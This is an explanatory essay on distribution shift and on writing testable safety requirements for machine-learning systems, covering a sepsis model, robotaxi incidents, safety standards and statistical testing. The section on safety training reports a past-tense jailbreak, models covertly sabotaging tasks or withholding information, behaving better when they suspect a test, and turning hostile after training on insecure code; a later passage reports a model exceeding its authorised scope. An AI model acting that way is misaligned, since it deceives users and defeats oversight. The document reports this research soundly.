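| Model B | 90% right | 40% right | 80% right |

Model B is better overall at the new hospital and would probably score better at the old one too, but it is clearly the wrong choice for one patient in five. The search by Salaudeen and colleagues can find such a group only after many models have been tested on labelled examples, so a hospital cannot use it to learn in advance which patients to worry about. The existence of such groups does mean that a rising average on shifted data is weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on spurious features.

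### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

The National Academies report that medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital frequently lose accuracy when used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. They explain that training trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common. They give no figures. The best-known figures on a deployed medical model are for a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

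The software company Epic built this model into its hospital records system, and hundreds of American hospitals had access to it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, using 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it about four times in five. In Michigan the AUC was 0.63, where random ranking would give 0.5. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis, two thirds of the total.

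Epic replied that the study had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the threshold would change the number of alerts but could not improve the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

A large part of the gap seems to have come from how people measured success rather than from unfamiliar patients. The Michigan team counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also counted scores from the three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors have often ordered tests and antibiotics, and those orders are in the records the model uses. A later Michigan study, which Fahad Kamran and colleagues published in 2024, also indicates that the model was largely picking up that somebody already suspected sepsis. The AUC was about 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, about 0.62 with scores from before the patient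 met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance with scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

Unfamiliar patients may also have contributed. Epic had developed the model on 2013 to 2015 records from other health systems and had defined sepsis differently. The published results do not separate these causes. Anyone comparing a developer's figure with a hospital's therefore first needs to check whether both measure the same thing.

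In a 2018 study of pneumonia by John Zech and colleagues, a network had an AUC of 0.93 on new x-rays from the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data, and 0.82 on x-rays from a third. Pneumonia was far more common in one of the two training systems than in the other, so ranking patients by system alone gave an AUC of 0.86. Because the training data combined both systems, the network could use signs of where an x-ray was taken to predict pneumonia, a shortcut that data from a single system would not have contained.

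### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. On 22 September 2025 one of its cars in Atlanta stopped at a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side, past the extended stop arm. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of this from the media and opened an investigation. By then the software had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

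An obvious guess is that the training data contained too few school buses. Waymo gave a different explanation when it recalled the software of 3,067 cars that December. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes the following sequence:

1. The software had for some time included a feature to stop the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses.
2. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed the way the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
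3. With the new predictions, the software in a car that was waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that the car was in the way.
4. The older feature then moved the car on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

According to this account, the buses were the same as before, but Waymo had changed the software. This could be called a distribution shift inside the system, because the feature for priority vehicles began to receive predictions unlike its earlier ones. A test of whether the camera images resembled the training images would not have detected the problem. The filing gives no accuracy figures for the new prediction method, which could have been better on average than the old one and still have caused this.

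Waymo's explanation does not cover every case. The company finished updating the cars on 17 November, yet the Austin school district recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the January incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear, dry morning, the car stopped and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles.

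The remote worker made the immediate mistake, but the question suggests that the software had not determined whether the signals were on. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo had also met the district in December to review data on different light patterns, so poor recognition may have played some part. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The inquiry aims partly to find out what caused the later incidents, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* explains. Unfamiliar input may therefore have caused some of these cases,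 though by the operator's account it did not cause the first series.

Waymo's cars performed well on average throughout. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying in January that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the seven weeks in which Waymo counted 12 citations for this fault included at least 14,000 encounters, so fewer than one in a thousand led to a citation. The true rate of violations was higher, since a citation requires somebody to record the car. Human drivers in Austin do this too, and the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, compared with 24 to Waymo. But about 98 per cent of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars all ran the same software, so a citation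 for one car did not change how the others drove until engineers updated the software.

Three other incidents in Waymo's fleet show that unfamiliar conditions can cause trouble in different ways. In April 2026, an empty car met a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Its software detected water that might be impassable, but the car only slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The error was in the response rather than the detection. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which the cars may operate.

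Waymo's failures on motorways are the closest match to the textbook problem of unfamiliar inputs, although construction zones are common on American motorways. Six times in April, its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into planned construction zones. In May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to failing to recognise the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo does not mention training data in the filing.

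The third incident happened during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out. Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars also requested confirmation from remote staff, and so many did so at once that the answers came late. A single dark traffic light was a familiar input, but with hundreds out at the same time, the cars met them more often than usual, and there were too few remote staff to answer the requests promptly.

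### What broad training data changes

The strongest evidence against pessimism about unfamiliar inputs is that developers have made many of them familiar. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. They compared it with a conventional network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Both models got 76.2 per cent right on the ordinary ImageNet test, but their accuracy differed greatly on other images of the same kinds of object.

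| Test images | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, re-collected test | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

CLIP's results also break the rule that accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs rises together, but here the model does better than the rule predicts. A conventional network with the same score on the original test would be expected to do far worse on the other tests.

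Sketches are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs but not for CLIP, whose training images came from the internet and include many sketches. Alex Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that the diversity of CLIP's training images explained most of its robustness, and that learning from captions contributed little. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the role of training data more directly in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They trained CLIP models on a web-scale dataset filtered to contain only natural photographs, then tested them on drawings and other renditions. Much of CLIP's advantage disappeared. They concluded that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalising to new domains, because the data already includes those domains.

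"Illusion" is a fair word for the scientific question, but the distinction matters less to a manufacturer. A car that handles snow because its developers collected images of snow is as safe in snow as one that generalised from dry roads, and perhaps safer. Collecting more varied data is the most successful remedy for distribution shift found so far, so performance drops measured on networks from 2018 are a poor guide to current ones. However, developers still don't know which inputs remain unfamiliar. ImageNet had few enough photographs for researchers to know roughly what was missing. In a dataset of several hundred million images from the web, the gaps are rarer, but nobody knows even roughly what they are, which makes them harder to find before they cause failures.

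### Tasks designed to be new

For some years, trained systems often failed at tasks that resembled nothing in their training, as we would expect if broad training data fully explained their successes. The National Academies describe a drone controller trained by reinforcement learning that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed it.

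The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how systems cope with novelty. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting and observing what happens. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was 0.50 per cent, as rescored in April. Models play through a harness, which is software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In September 2026 the foundation reported a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information is available to the model.

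A rise like that in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that trained systems can only repeat what is in their data. It does not refute the argument about supervised learning, because these systems were also trained with reinforcement learning and continue to receive information during a game. A model that presses a key and sees a block move gains a new example from that environment before its next move. The pedestrian component, however, must apply a fixed function within a tenth of a second, and the car cannot safely use trial and error to find out what an unfamiliar shape is.

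It is also uncertain how new the games still were. The foundation keeps the scored games from the public, but after March every developer knew what kind of game to expect and could have trained models on similar ones. Part of the gain may therefore have come, like CLIP's, from a kind of task becoming familiar. Nobody can tell from the published scores how large that part is. Even if it is large, the result is impressive, because a model that can learn unknown rules within a game is useful however the developers achieved it.

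The scores are also limited as evidence of safety, because they measure how efficiently a system completes games compared with people, and losing a game harms no one. A score of 62.7 per cent is therefore not a probability of success, and 99.9 per cent does not mean one harmful failure in a thousand. Even if a camera component were right 99.9 per cent of the time on unfamiliar images, that average would not show whether its errors were scattered over harmless frames or all involved the same child on a sledge.

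### Whether safety training carries over

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests by giving them examples, but the examples cannot include every way of asking. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion reworded harmful requests as questions about how people used to do such things. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, complied with 1 per cent of the direct requests. With up to 20 rewordings of each request, it complied at least once with 88 per cent. Part of that increase comes from having 20 attempts, but the change in wording was slight, and the model clearly understood the reworded questions. Its ability to answer carried over to the past tense better than its training to refuse did. When the researchers added refusals of past-tense requests to another model's training data, the problem largely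 went away.

Newer training methods generalise better to unfamiliar inputs. In late 2024 OpenAI described a method that teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about the policy before answering. Models trained this way resisted harmful requests that were encoded or written in other languages, even when their safety examples were all in plain English.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, adapted this method in 2025 to reduce covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user or secretly sabotaging a task. They tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training examples. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. This is probably the best published evidence that safety training can work in situations it did not cover.

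Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AI should enslave people. The training examples fitted "write insecure code" and "be malicious" equally well, and training moved the model partly towards the second.

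The figure of 0.4 per cent for o3 also needs caution, because the rate of covert actions in ordinary use could be higher. After the training, the model's written reasoning more often included statements that it was probably in a test, and Schoen and colleagues found that such awareness itself lowers the rate. In ordinary use, a model has less reason to conclude that it is being tested.

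## Safety requirements that a test could show to be false

Whether 0.4 per cent is an acceptable rate of covert actions depends on how much harm such actions do, how much harm people will tolerate, and who decides whether an action was covert. Testing cannot settle these questions, so people have to settle them first. They can then write a falsifiable requirement, which is one exact enough that some possible observation would show that the system fails it. "The component reliably detects pedestrians" is not falsifiable, because after any miss the manufacturer could reply that "reliably" never meant "always".

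### One failure and many passes

Suppose a manufacturer promises that its camera component never misses a pedestrian within 30 metres in daylight. One missed pedestrian would refute this, but a million detections would not prove it, because the component might still miss the next person, who may be pulling a sledge. Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry in the 1930s. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra later applied it to software, where testing can reveal faults in a program but cannot show that it has none. Passing tests would prove the promise only if engineers could try every possible input, and a camera can produce far too many images for that.

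If developers promise that a learned component will never make a particular error, the promise will almost certainly prove false. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) advises engineers to assume that such a component will fail from time to time. The camera component gets 1 per cent of its test images wrong, so its developers have good reason to think such a promise false before they make it. They can instead promise a maximum error rate, such as at most one missed pedestrian in 10,000.

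A claim about a miss rate is harder to refute. Three misses in the first ten encounters do not strictly contradict a rate of 1 in 10,000, because that result is possible, though extremely improbable. The developers therefore have to decide in advance how improbable a result must be before they give up the claim.

Safety requirements also have to state an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Suppose the component misses 1 in 20,000 adults and 1 in 2,000 small children. If 2 per cent of the people it encounters are small children, it misses about 1 person in 17,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000. On a route past several nursery schools, where the share is 20 per cent, it misses about 1 in 7,000, which exceeds the limit. Without a profile, the component has no single miss rate to compare with the limit.

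Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes such a requirement as a contract between the component and its surroundings:

Pr(guarantee holds, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion

The assumptions are the operating conditions, the guarantee is what the component must do under them, and the acceptance criterion here would be a probability of 0.9999. That probability depends on the operational profile, which Burton points out nobody can fully know for something as complex as driving. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation, and developers should choose test cases in the proportions they expect in use.

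### From a hazard to a line of code

Besides testing the finished product, engineers of conventional systems derive its safety requirements from hazards. For the program that brakes whenever radar detects an object within stopping distance, the hazard is a collision with something in the road. The engineers derive a safety goal from this hazard, then a requirement from the goal, for instance that the program must send a brake command within a tenth of a second after the radar detects such an object. A designer assigns this requirement to a module that calculates the stopping distance, a programmer writes the module, and a tester tries it with objects just inside and just outside that distance.

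The engineers record every link in this chain, a practice called traceability. When a test fails, they can follow the links down to the faulty line of code and up to the hazards it affects. They can also use the links to find which code to rewrite and which tests to repeat when a requirement changes.

For the camera component, Salay and colleagues note that developers can still trace "identify pedestrians" to the hazard of hitting one, write detailed requirements for the training images, and check the images against them. Developers cannot continue the chain through training. No single parameter among the component's millions handles wheelchair users, so nobody can inspect the part that implements that requirement. Agreement with the training set does not verify the component either, because the algorithm adjusts the parameters to produce that agreement.

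Faulty components are also hard to repair. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, observe that engineers have great difficulty finding the root cause of a wrong output. Engineers also cannot tell in detail what retraining has changed, so they have to validate the whole system again each time. For example, if they retrain a component on images of wheelchair users, they can no longer rely on its earlier test results for children.

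### Training examples as a specification

The National Academies explain that a learned component has training examples instead of a written specification. They add that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every camera image in combination with every reading from a car's laser scanner. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is roughly that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs.

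A training set makes a poor requirement because no behaviour on new inputs can violate it. The training set here contains nobody like the man with the sledge, so both "clear" and "pedestrian ahead" are consistent with it. Some of the annotators' labels are also wrong under the sixth city's rules, such as "vehicle" for scooter riders.

Developers cannot write the missing specification in full because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, which is also an obstacle to formal proofs. Salay and colleagues, following Bernd Spanfelner and colleagues (2012), suggest that a complete specification may not exist. People seem to recognise categories such as "pedestrian" partly by rules and partly from examples. If so, the task cannot be fully specified for the same reason that developers use machine learning for it. Developers can still use partial rules to reject some false detections. One example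 from Salay and colleagues is that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall.

Developers can also write requirements for the data. The National Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and stating, for each, how much training data the component needs and how the data must vary. Counting the images would show whether a data set meets a requirement for, for example, 5,000 images of wheelchair users in low sun. But a component trained on a data set that meets this requirement could still fail to detect wheelchair users.

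### What the standards and EU law require

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, assumes that engineers can specify each component completely. Salay and colleagues gave an early account of how learned components break this assumption. The standard lists 34 techniques for developing software units, and they judged that about 40 per cent of these do not apply to a learned component at all. One such technique, a rule against using the same variable name for more than one purpose, is meaningless for a neural network. Where a function depends on perception, they recommended replacing the demand for complete specification with requirements for partial specifications, measures of how well the training data cover the task, and redundant components.

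Three years later, Morikawa and Matsubara still read the functional-safety standards as ruling out probabilities in safety requirements. On that reading, developers may only write requirements that something must never happen, which learned components cannot meet.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, allows for failure rates. It covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when the camera component works as built but still misses the sledge. Burton explains that developers must set a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, as well as validation targets, which are test results that would support the claim that the system meets the criterion. They must also look for hazardous situations that nobody has listed yet. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from the standard in which detection software ignores a skateboard because it moves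 faster than the people walking in the training data.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including whether training and test data are diverse and sufficient, for instance in people's size, age and pose. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case. None of the three standards sets a limit on how many pedestrians a car may miss. Developers choose that limit and defend it, much as they must under the UN rules of June 2026.

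An older UN regulation, for automated lane keeping, is closer to a driving test. According to the National Academies, it requires a vehicle to pass a standard set of scenarios before approval. A system can clearly fail such a test, and the result is easy to check, but developers can tune the system to scenarios they know. For testing deployed systems generally, the National Academies therefore suggest that a committee of experts regularly update and randomise the scenarios.

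The EU AI Act contains both vague and testable requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their life. No test could show that a system falls short of this requirement until someone defines "appropriate". But developers must also state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and a customer could check those figures and find them false. Article 9 also requires developers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand.

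These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle rules and only obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it revises those rules.

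### A requirement for the camera component

The standards don't set the numbers, so the developers of the camera component must define "reliably detects pedestrians" precisely themselves. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York, includes a sample requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians "on or close to the crossing" in their correct position. The requirement gives an exact distance but doesn't define "close to". It also sets no detection rate, so a single miss would show that the car fails it.

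Burton points out that a phrase like "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or how hidden the pedestrian may be, or how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) adds that developers should state in a single requirement both the required performance and the conditions under which it must hold, because neither can be tested without the other. Such a requirement might read as follows:

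| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Any person outside a vehicle, whether standing, sitting or lying, including people in wheelchairs and on sledges, skateboards or scooters |
| Conditions | Public streets in the sixth city, dry road, between sunrise and sunset, car travelling at no more than 50 kilometres an hour |
| Encounter | A person at least half visible to the camera comes within 30 metres ahead of the car |
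| Miss | The component answers "clear" in the first six frames of the encounter |
| Rate | At most 1 miss in 10,000 encounters |
| Operational profile | Encounters on a random sample of trips from a full year of ordinary service |
| Confidence level | 95 per cent |
| Test oracle | Two annotators who see the camera and laser recordings but not the component's answers, with a third to decide if they disagree |
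| Result of 30,000 independent encounters | No misses: the developers have shown that the component meets the rate. Seven or more: the test has refuted the claim |

The limit of six frames comes from the car's stopping distance. If the component first reports the person in the sixth frame, up to 0.6 seconds have passed, in which a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 8.3 metres. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car travels another 4.2 metres before the brakes respond and 13.8 metres while braking. It stops after 26.3 metres in total, just under 4 metres short of the person.

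The rate comes from a goal for the whole car. Suppose the manufacturer accepts one collision with a missed pedestrian in 10 million kilometres, and its cars have one encounter per kilometre. At 1 miss in 10,000, the component misses 1,000 people over that distance, so the radar program has to prevent 999 of the 1,000 collisions. The AMLAS guidance recommends taking such backups into account, because they reduce what the learned component has to achieve. The calculation assumes that radar works as well for the people the camera misses as for everyone else, and engineers should test that separately. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points to a gap in earlier work on deriving a component's requirements from the system's safety objectives.

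The last row follows from the miss rate. If the component misses exactly 1 person in 10,000, 30,000 encounters will produce three misses on average, no misses about 5 per cent of the time, and seven or more about 3 per cent of the time. With between one and six misses, the test neither establishes nor refutes the claim. The developers must fix the number of encounters before the test, because if they could keep driving until they had 30,000 encounters in a row without a miss, even a bad component would eventually pass.

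Exact conditions also prevent excuses. If the requirement covered "good light", the manufacturer could answer any miss by saying that the light had not been good. Defining the conditions by sunrise and sunset prevents this, because an almanac lists those times before any collision happens.

### What the requirement leaves out

A component that always answers "pedestrian ahead" would meet this requirement. The car would never move, or would brake so often that other drivers ran into it. The developers therefore need a second requirement that limits false alarms, say to one needless braking in 10,000 kilometres. Any change that makes one requirement easier to meet may make the other harder.

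The rate is also an average, so if wheelchair users account for 1 encounter in 10,000, it could hide the fact that a component misses all of them. A separate limit for wheelchair users would address this, but a test with 30,000 encounters would include only about three of them.

The test oracle is another weak point. Suppose the annotators overlook 1 person in 1,000, ten times the rate allowed for the component. Random oversights would do little harm, but a person in dark clothes against a dark wall is hard for both the annotators and the component to see, so some of the component's worst misses would never be counted. The laser recordings help because they do not depend on contrast. Staged tests would help more because the testers know where they put each dummy.

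Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, describe a deeper problem with the conditions in such requirements. People describe an operating domain in terms such as weather, road layout and time of day, but a network works on arrays of numbers, and the conditions that are hard for it need not be the ones that are hard for people. A network may work well in fog but fail on a mural; their example is a picture of street art that a detector labelled a bus. They propose examining each model to find out where it actually works, but are unsure how feasible this is. Until someone manages it, a condition such as "dry road, between sunrise and sunset" is a human guess about where the component starts to have difficulty.

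A requirement can also omit the case that matters. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. Because it was a demonstration, they deliberately and openly limited the requirements to people in upright poses, so the system could pass every test and still let the car drive over somebody who had fallen. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Ryan and McDermid recall that its software kept changing its classification of her and losing track of her path. The official investigation found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. No test against the existing requirements would have exposed that omission.

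The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are sound. This should catch an oversight by a single team, though teams with the same training may well overlook the same things.

### Being safe and being shown to be safe

Some people argue that a system cannot be called safe unless it has a stated requirement that a test could show it fails to meet. For example, a manufacturer rates a metal rod for a certain load, over a certain time and range of temperatures, and a rod that bends under those conditions has failed. Many machine-learning models, especially language models, have no such rating. Testers can report the faults they found in such a model, but not that it passed, because no standard was set. On this view, a model released without a statement of what it is safe for, and without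 evidence that it meets that statement, is unsafe.

The best reply is that a car's safety doesn't depend on whether a standard exists. Suppose the same rod meets the safety standard for some part of a car. If nobody had ever written that standard, the rod would still carry the same load and the car would be just as safe. Grizzly bears have no safety standard either, yet people can sensibly say when it is dangerous to approach one. The standard does affect whether an engineer has good reason to fit the rod. Using it without any standard or test would be foolish, even if it happened to hold.

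The reply is right about the rod, but a narrower version of the argument still holds. Whether a system will cause harm depends on the system and how it is used, but people can assess a claim that it is safe only if whoever makes the claim has said what harm would count against it. A company that calls its model safe because nobody has yet convinced it otherwise has made no claim that anyone could check. The standard also has to reflect real use, since a rod can pass a test that has little to do with the loads in a real car.

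Even if the component in the worked example meets the requirement, a test may fail to show it. Suppose its true rate is 1 miss in 20,000 encounters, half of what the requirement allows. In a test of 30,000 encounters, it would have about a 78 per cent chance of missing at least one person. If it did, the developers could not claim to have shown that it meets the requirement.

Testing without a formal requirement also has some value. If skilled people try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is evidence that the behaviour is hard to produce. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard they tried and what they thought to try.

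### Thresholds for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models cannot write an operational profile the way a car manufacturer can, because people use these models for almost anything. Several companies instead define capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, but the company may still release it.

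A single demonstration proves that a model can do something, but failed attempts never prove that it cannot, because users might succeed with another prompt, another tool or more effort. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026).

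The wording describes the state of the evidence and corresponds to the middle result in the pedestrian test, where one to six misses are inconclusive. OpenAI acted as though Astra might have crossed the threshold, which places the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. It classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

This caution makes sense when a mistake could do great harm, but if a company never states which results would let it rule a capability out, it can say "cannot rule out" about every sufficiently strong model indefinitely. The company could set such a condition in advance, for instance that a named outside team with full access to the model, a fixed budget and three months fails to break into any of 20 agreed test systems. The team's failure would not prove that the model lacks the capability, but everyone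 would know what the company had claimed and what would have refuted it.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Staying within scope is a requirement on what a model does rather than what it can do, and it is much easier to test than "the model is safe" or "the model is aligned". Before an agent starts work, people can list the computers, files and accounts it may use. Logs then record what it used, so testers can compare the two lists to decide whether the agent passed.

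The requirement still contains the vague word "reliably". The press accounts do not give the number of tests, how often the model exceeded its scope, or what rate OpenAI would have accepted. OpenAI may have these figures internally, but unless it publishes them, outsiders cannot tell whether a later version passes because the model has improved or because the company has relaxed the requirement.

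## What random testing can establish

Developers can check a stated failure rate through statistical testing. They draw test cases at random from the operational profile, run the system on each one, check the output with a test oracle, and infer an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of failures. This requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, which makes it attractive for learned components, but the number of tests needed rises steeply as the permitted failure rate falls.

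### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails on one randomly drawn case. If the cases are independent, the probability that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a system fails on a random input with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. This equals 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p and ln 0.05 ≈ −3. At any higher failure rate, the system would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of failing at least once. So n tests without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, and a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free tests. For the same 30,000 tests, the looser Hoeffding inequality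 gives a margin of about 0.8 per cent, nearly eighty times as large as the 3/n bound.

The test can also allow for a few failures if the developers plan a larger sample beforehand:

| Failures allowed | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 77,500 |

Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical", which is an exaggeration for a rate like this one. But if the developers retrain the component to fix the failure, they have a new component and must restart the test count from zero.

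A component that passes a test at the 95 per cent confidence level can have much less than a 95 per cent chance of meeting the requirement. Suppose 1,000 components go through the 30,000-case test. Fifty never fail, and the other 950 fail slightly more often than 1 time in 10,000. All fifty good components pass, but so do about 47 of the others, so nearly half of those that pass do not meet the requirement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes this classical confidence, which measures how severely the test challenges an unreliable system, from Bayesian confidence, the probability that the claim is true given all the evidence.

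Bloomfield and Rushby explain that valid sampling is hard even for a rate of 1 in 1,000. The test equipment has to reproduce the real environment, the operational profile has to be accurate, and the oracle has to be right. Engineers also have to rule out effects that build up over time, such as a program slowly filling its memory until it crashes on the third day.

Recordings from ordinary service can replace staged tests, but they are hard to judge afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. The recording shows whether it was safe to proceed if the car did so, but when the monitor makes the car brake, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, for example by simulation. The paper also shows that failure logs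 that don't separate false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

### Fog at night

Suppose the manufacturer extends the camera component to night driving, and the new version fails on every image of pedestrians in fog at night but makes no other mistakes. Where the developers test it, such images are 1 in 100,000. The probability that 30,000 random tests contain none of them is

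(1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The component has a 74 per cent chance of passing every test, and the developers claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The claim is true where they tested the component, because the actual failure rate there is 1 in 100,000.

The cars then go to a city on a foggy coast, where 1 image in 1,000 shows pedestrians in fog at night. The component's failure rate there is 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound that the developers claimed, although the component has not changed. The weight-ratio theorem covers this shift in principle, but it only guarantees a failure rate below 1 in 100, because the foggy images are now 100 times as common. If the cars drove only on foggy nights, the component would miss every pedestrian.

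If the developers took a larger sample from the original place, they would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of including even one foggy image with pedestrians. In the new city they would need only about 3,000. They could also search for fog deliberately, but a random sample from the new city can include fog even if nobody has thought of it. The sample does have to cover the right months, because one from July might contain no fog at all.

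### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined service life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that these aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights in total, each lasting about 90 minutes, so the permitted rate is roughly one failure in a billion hours.

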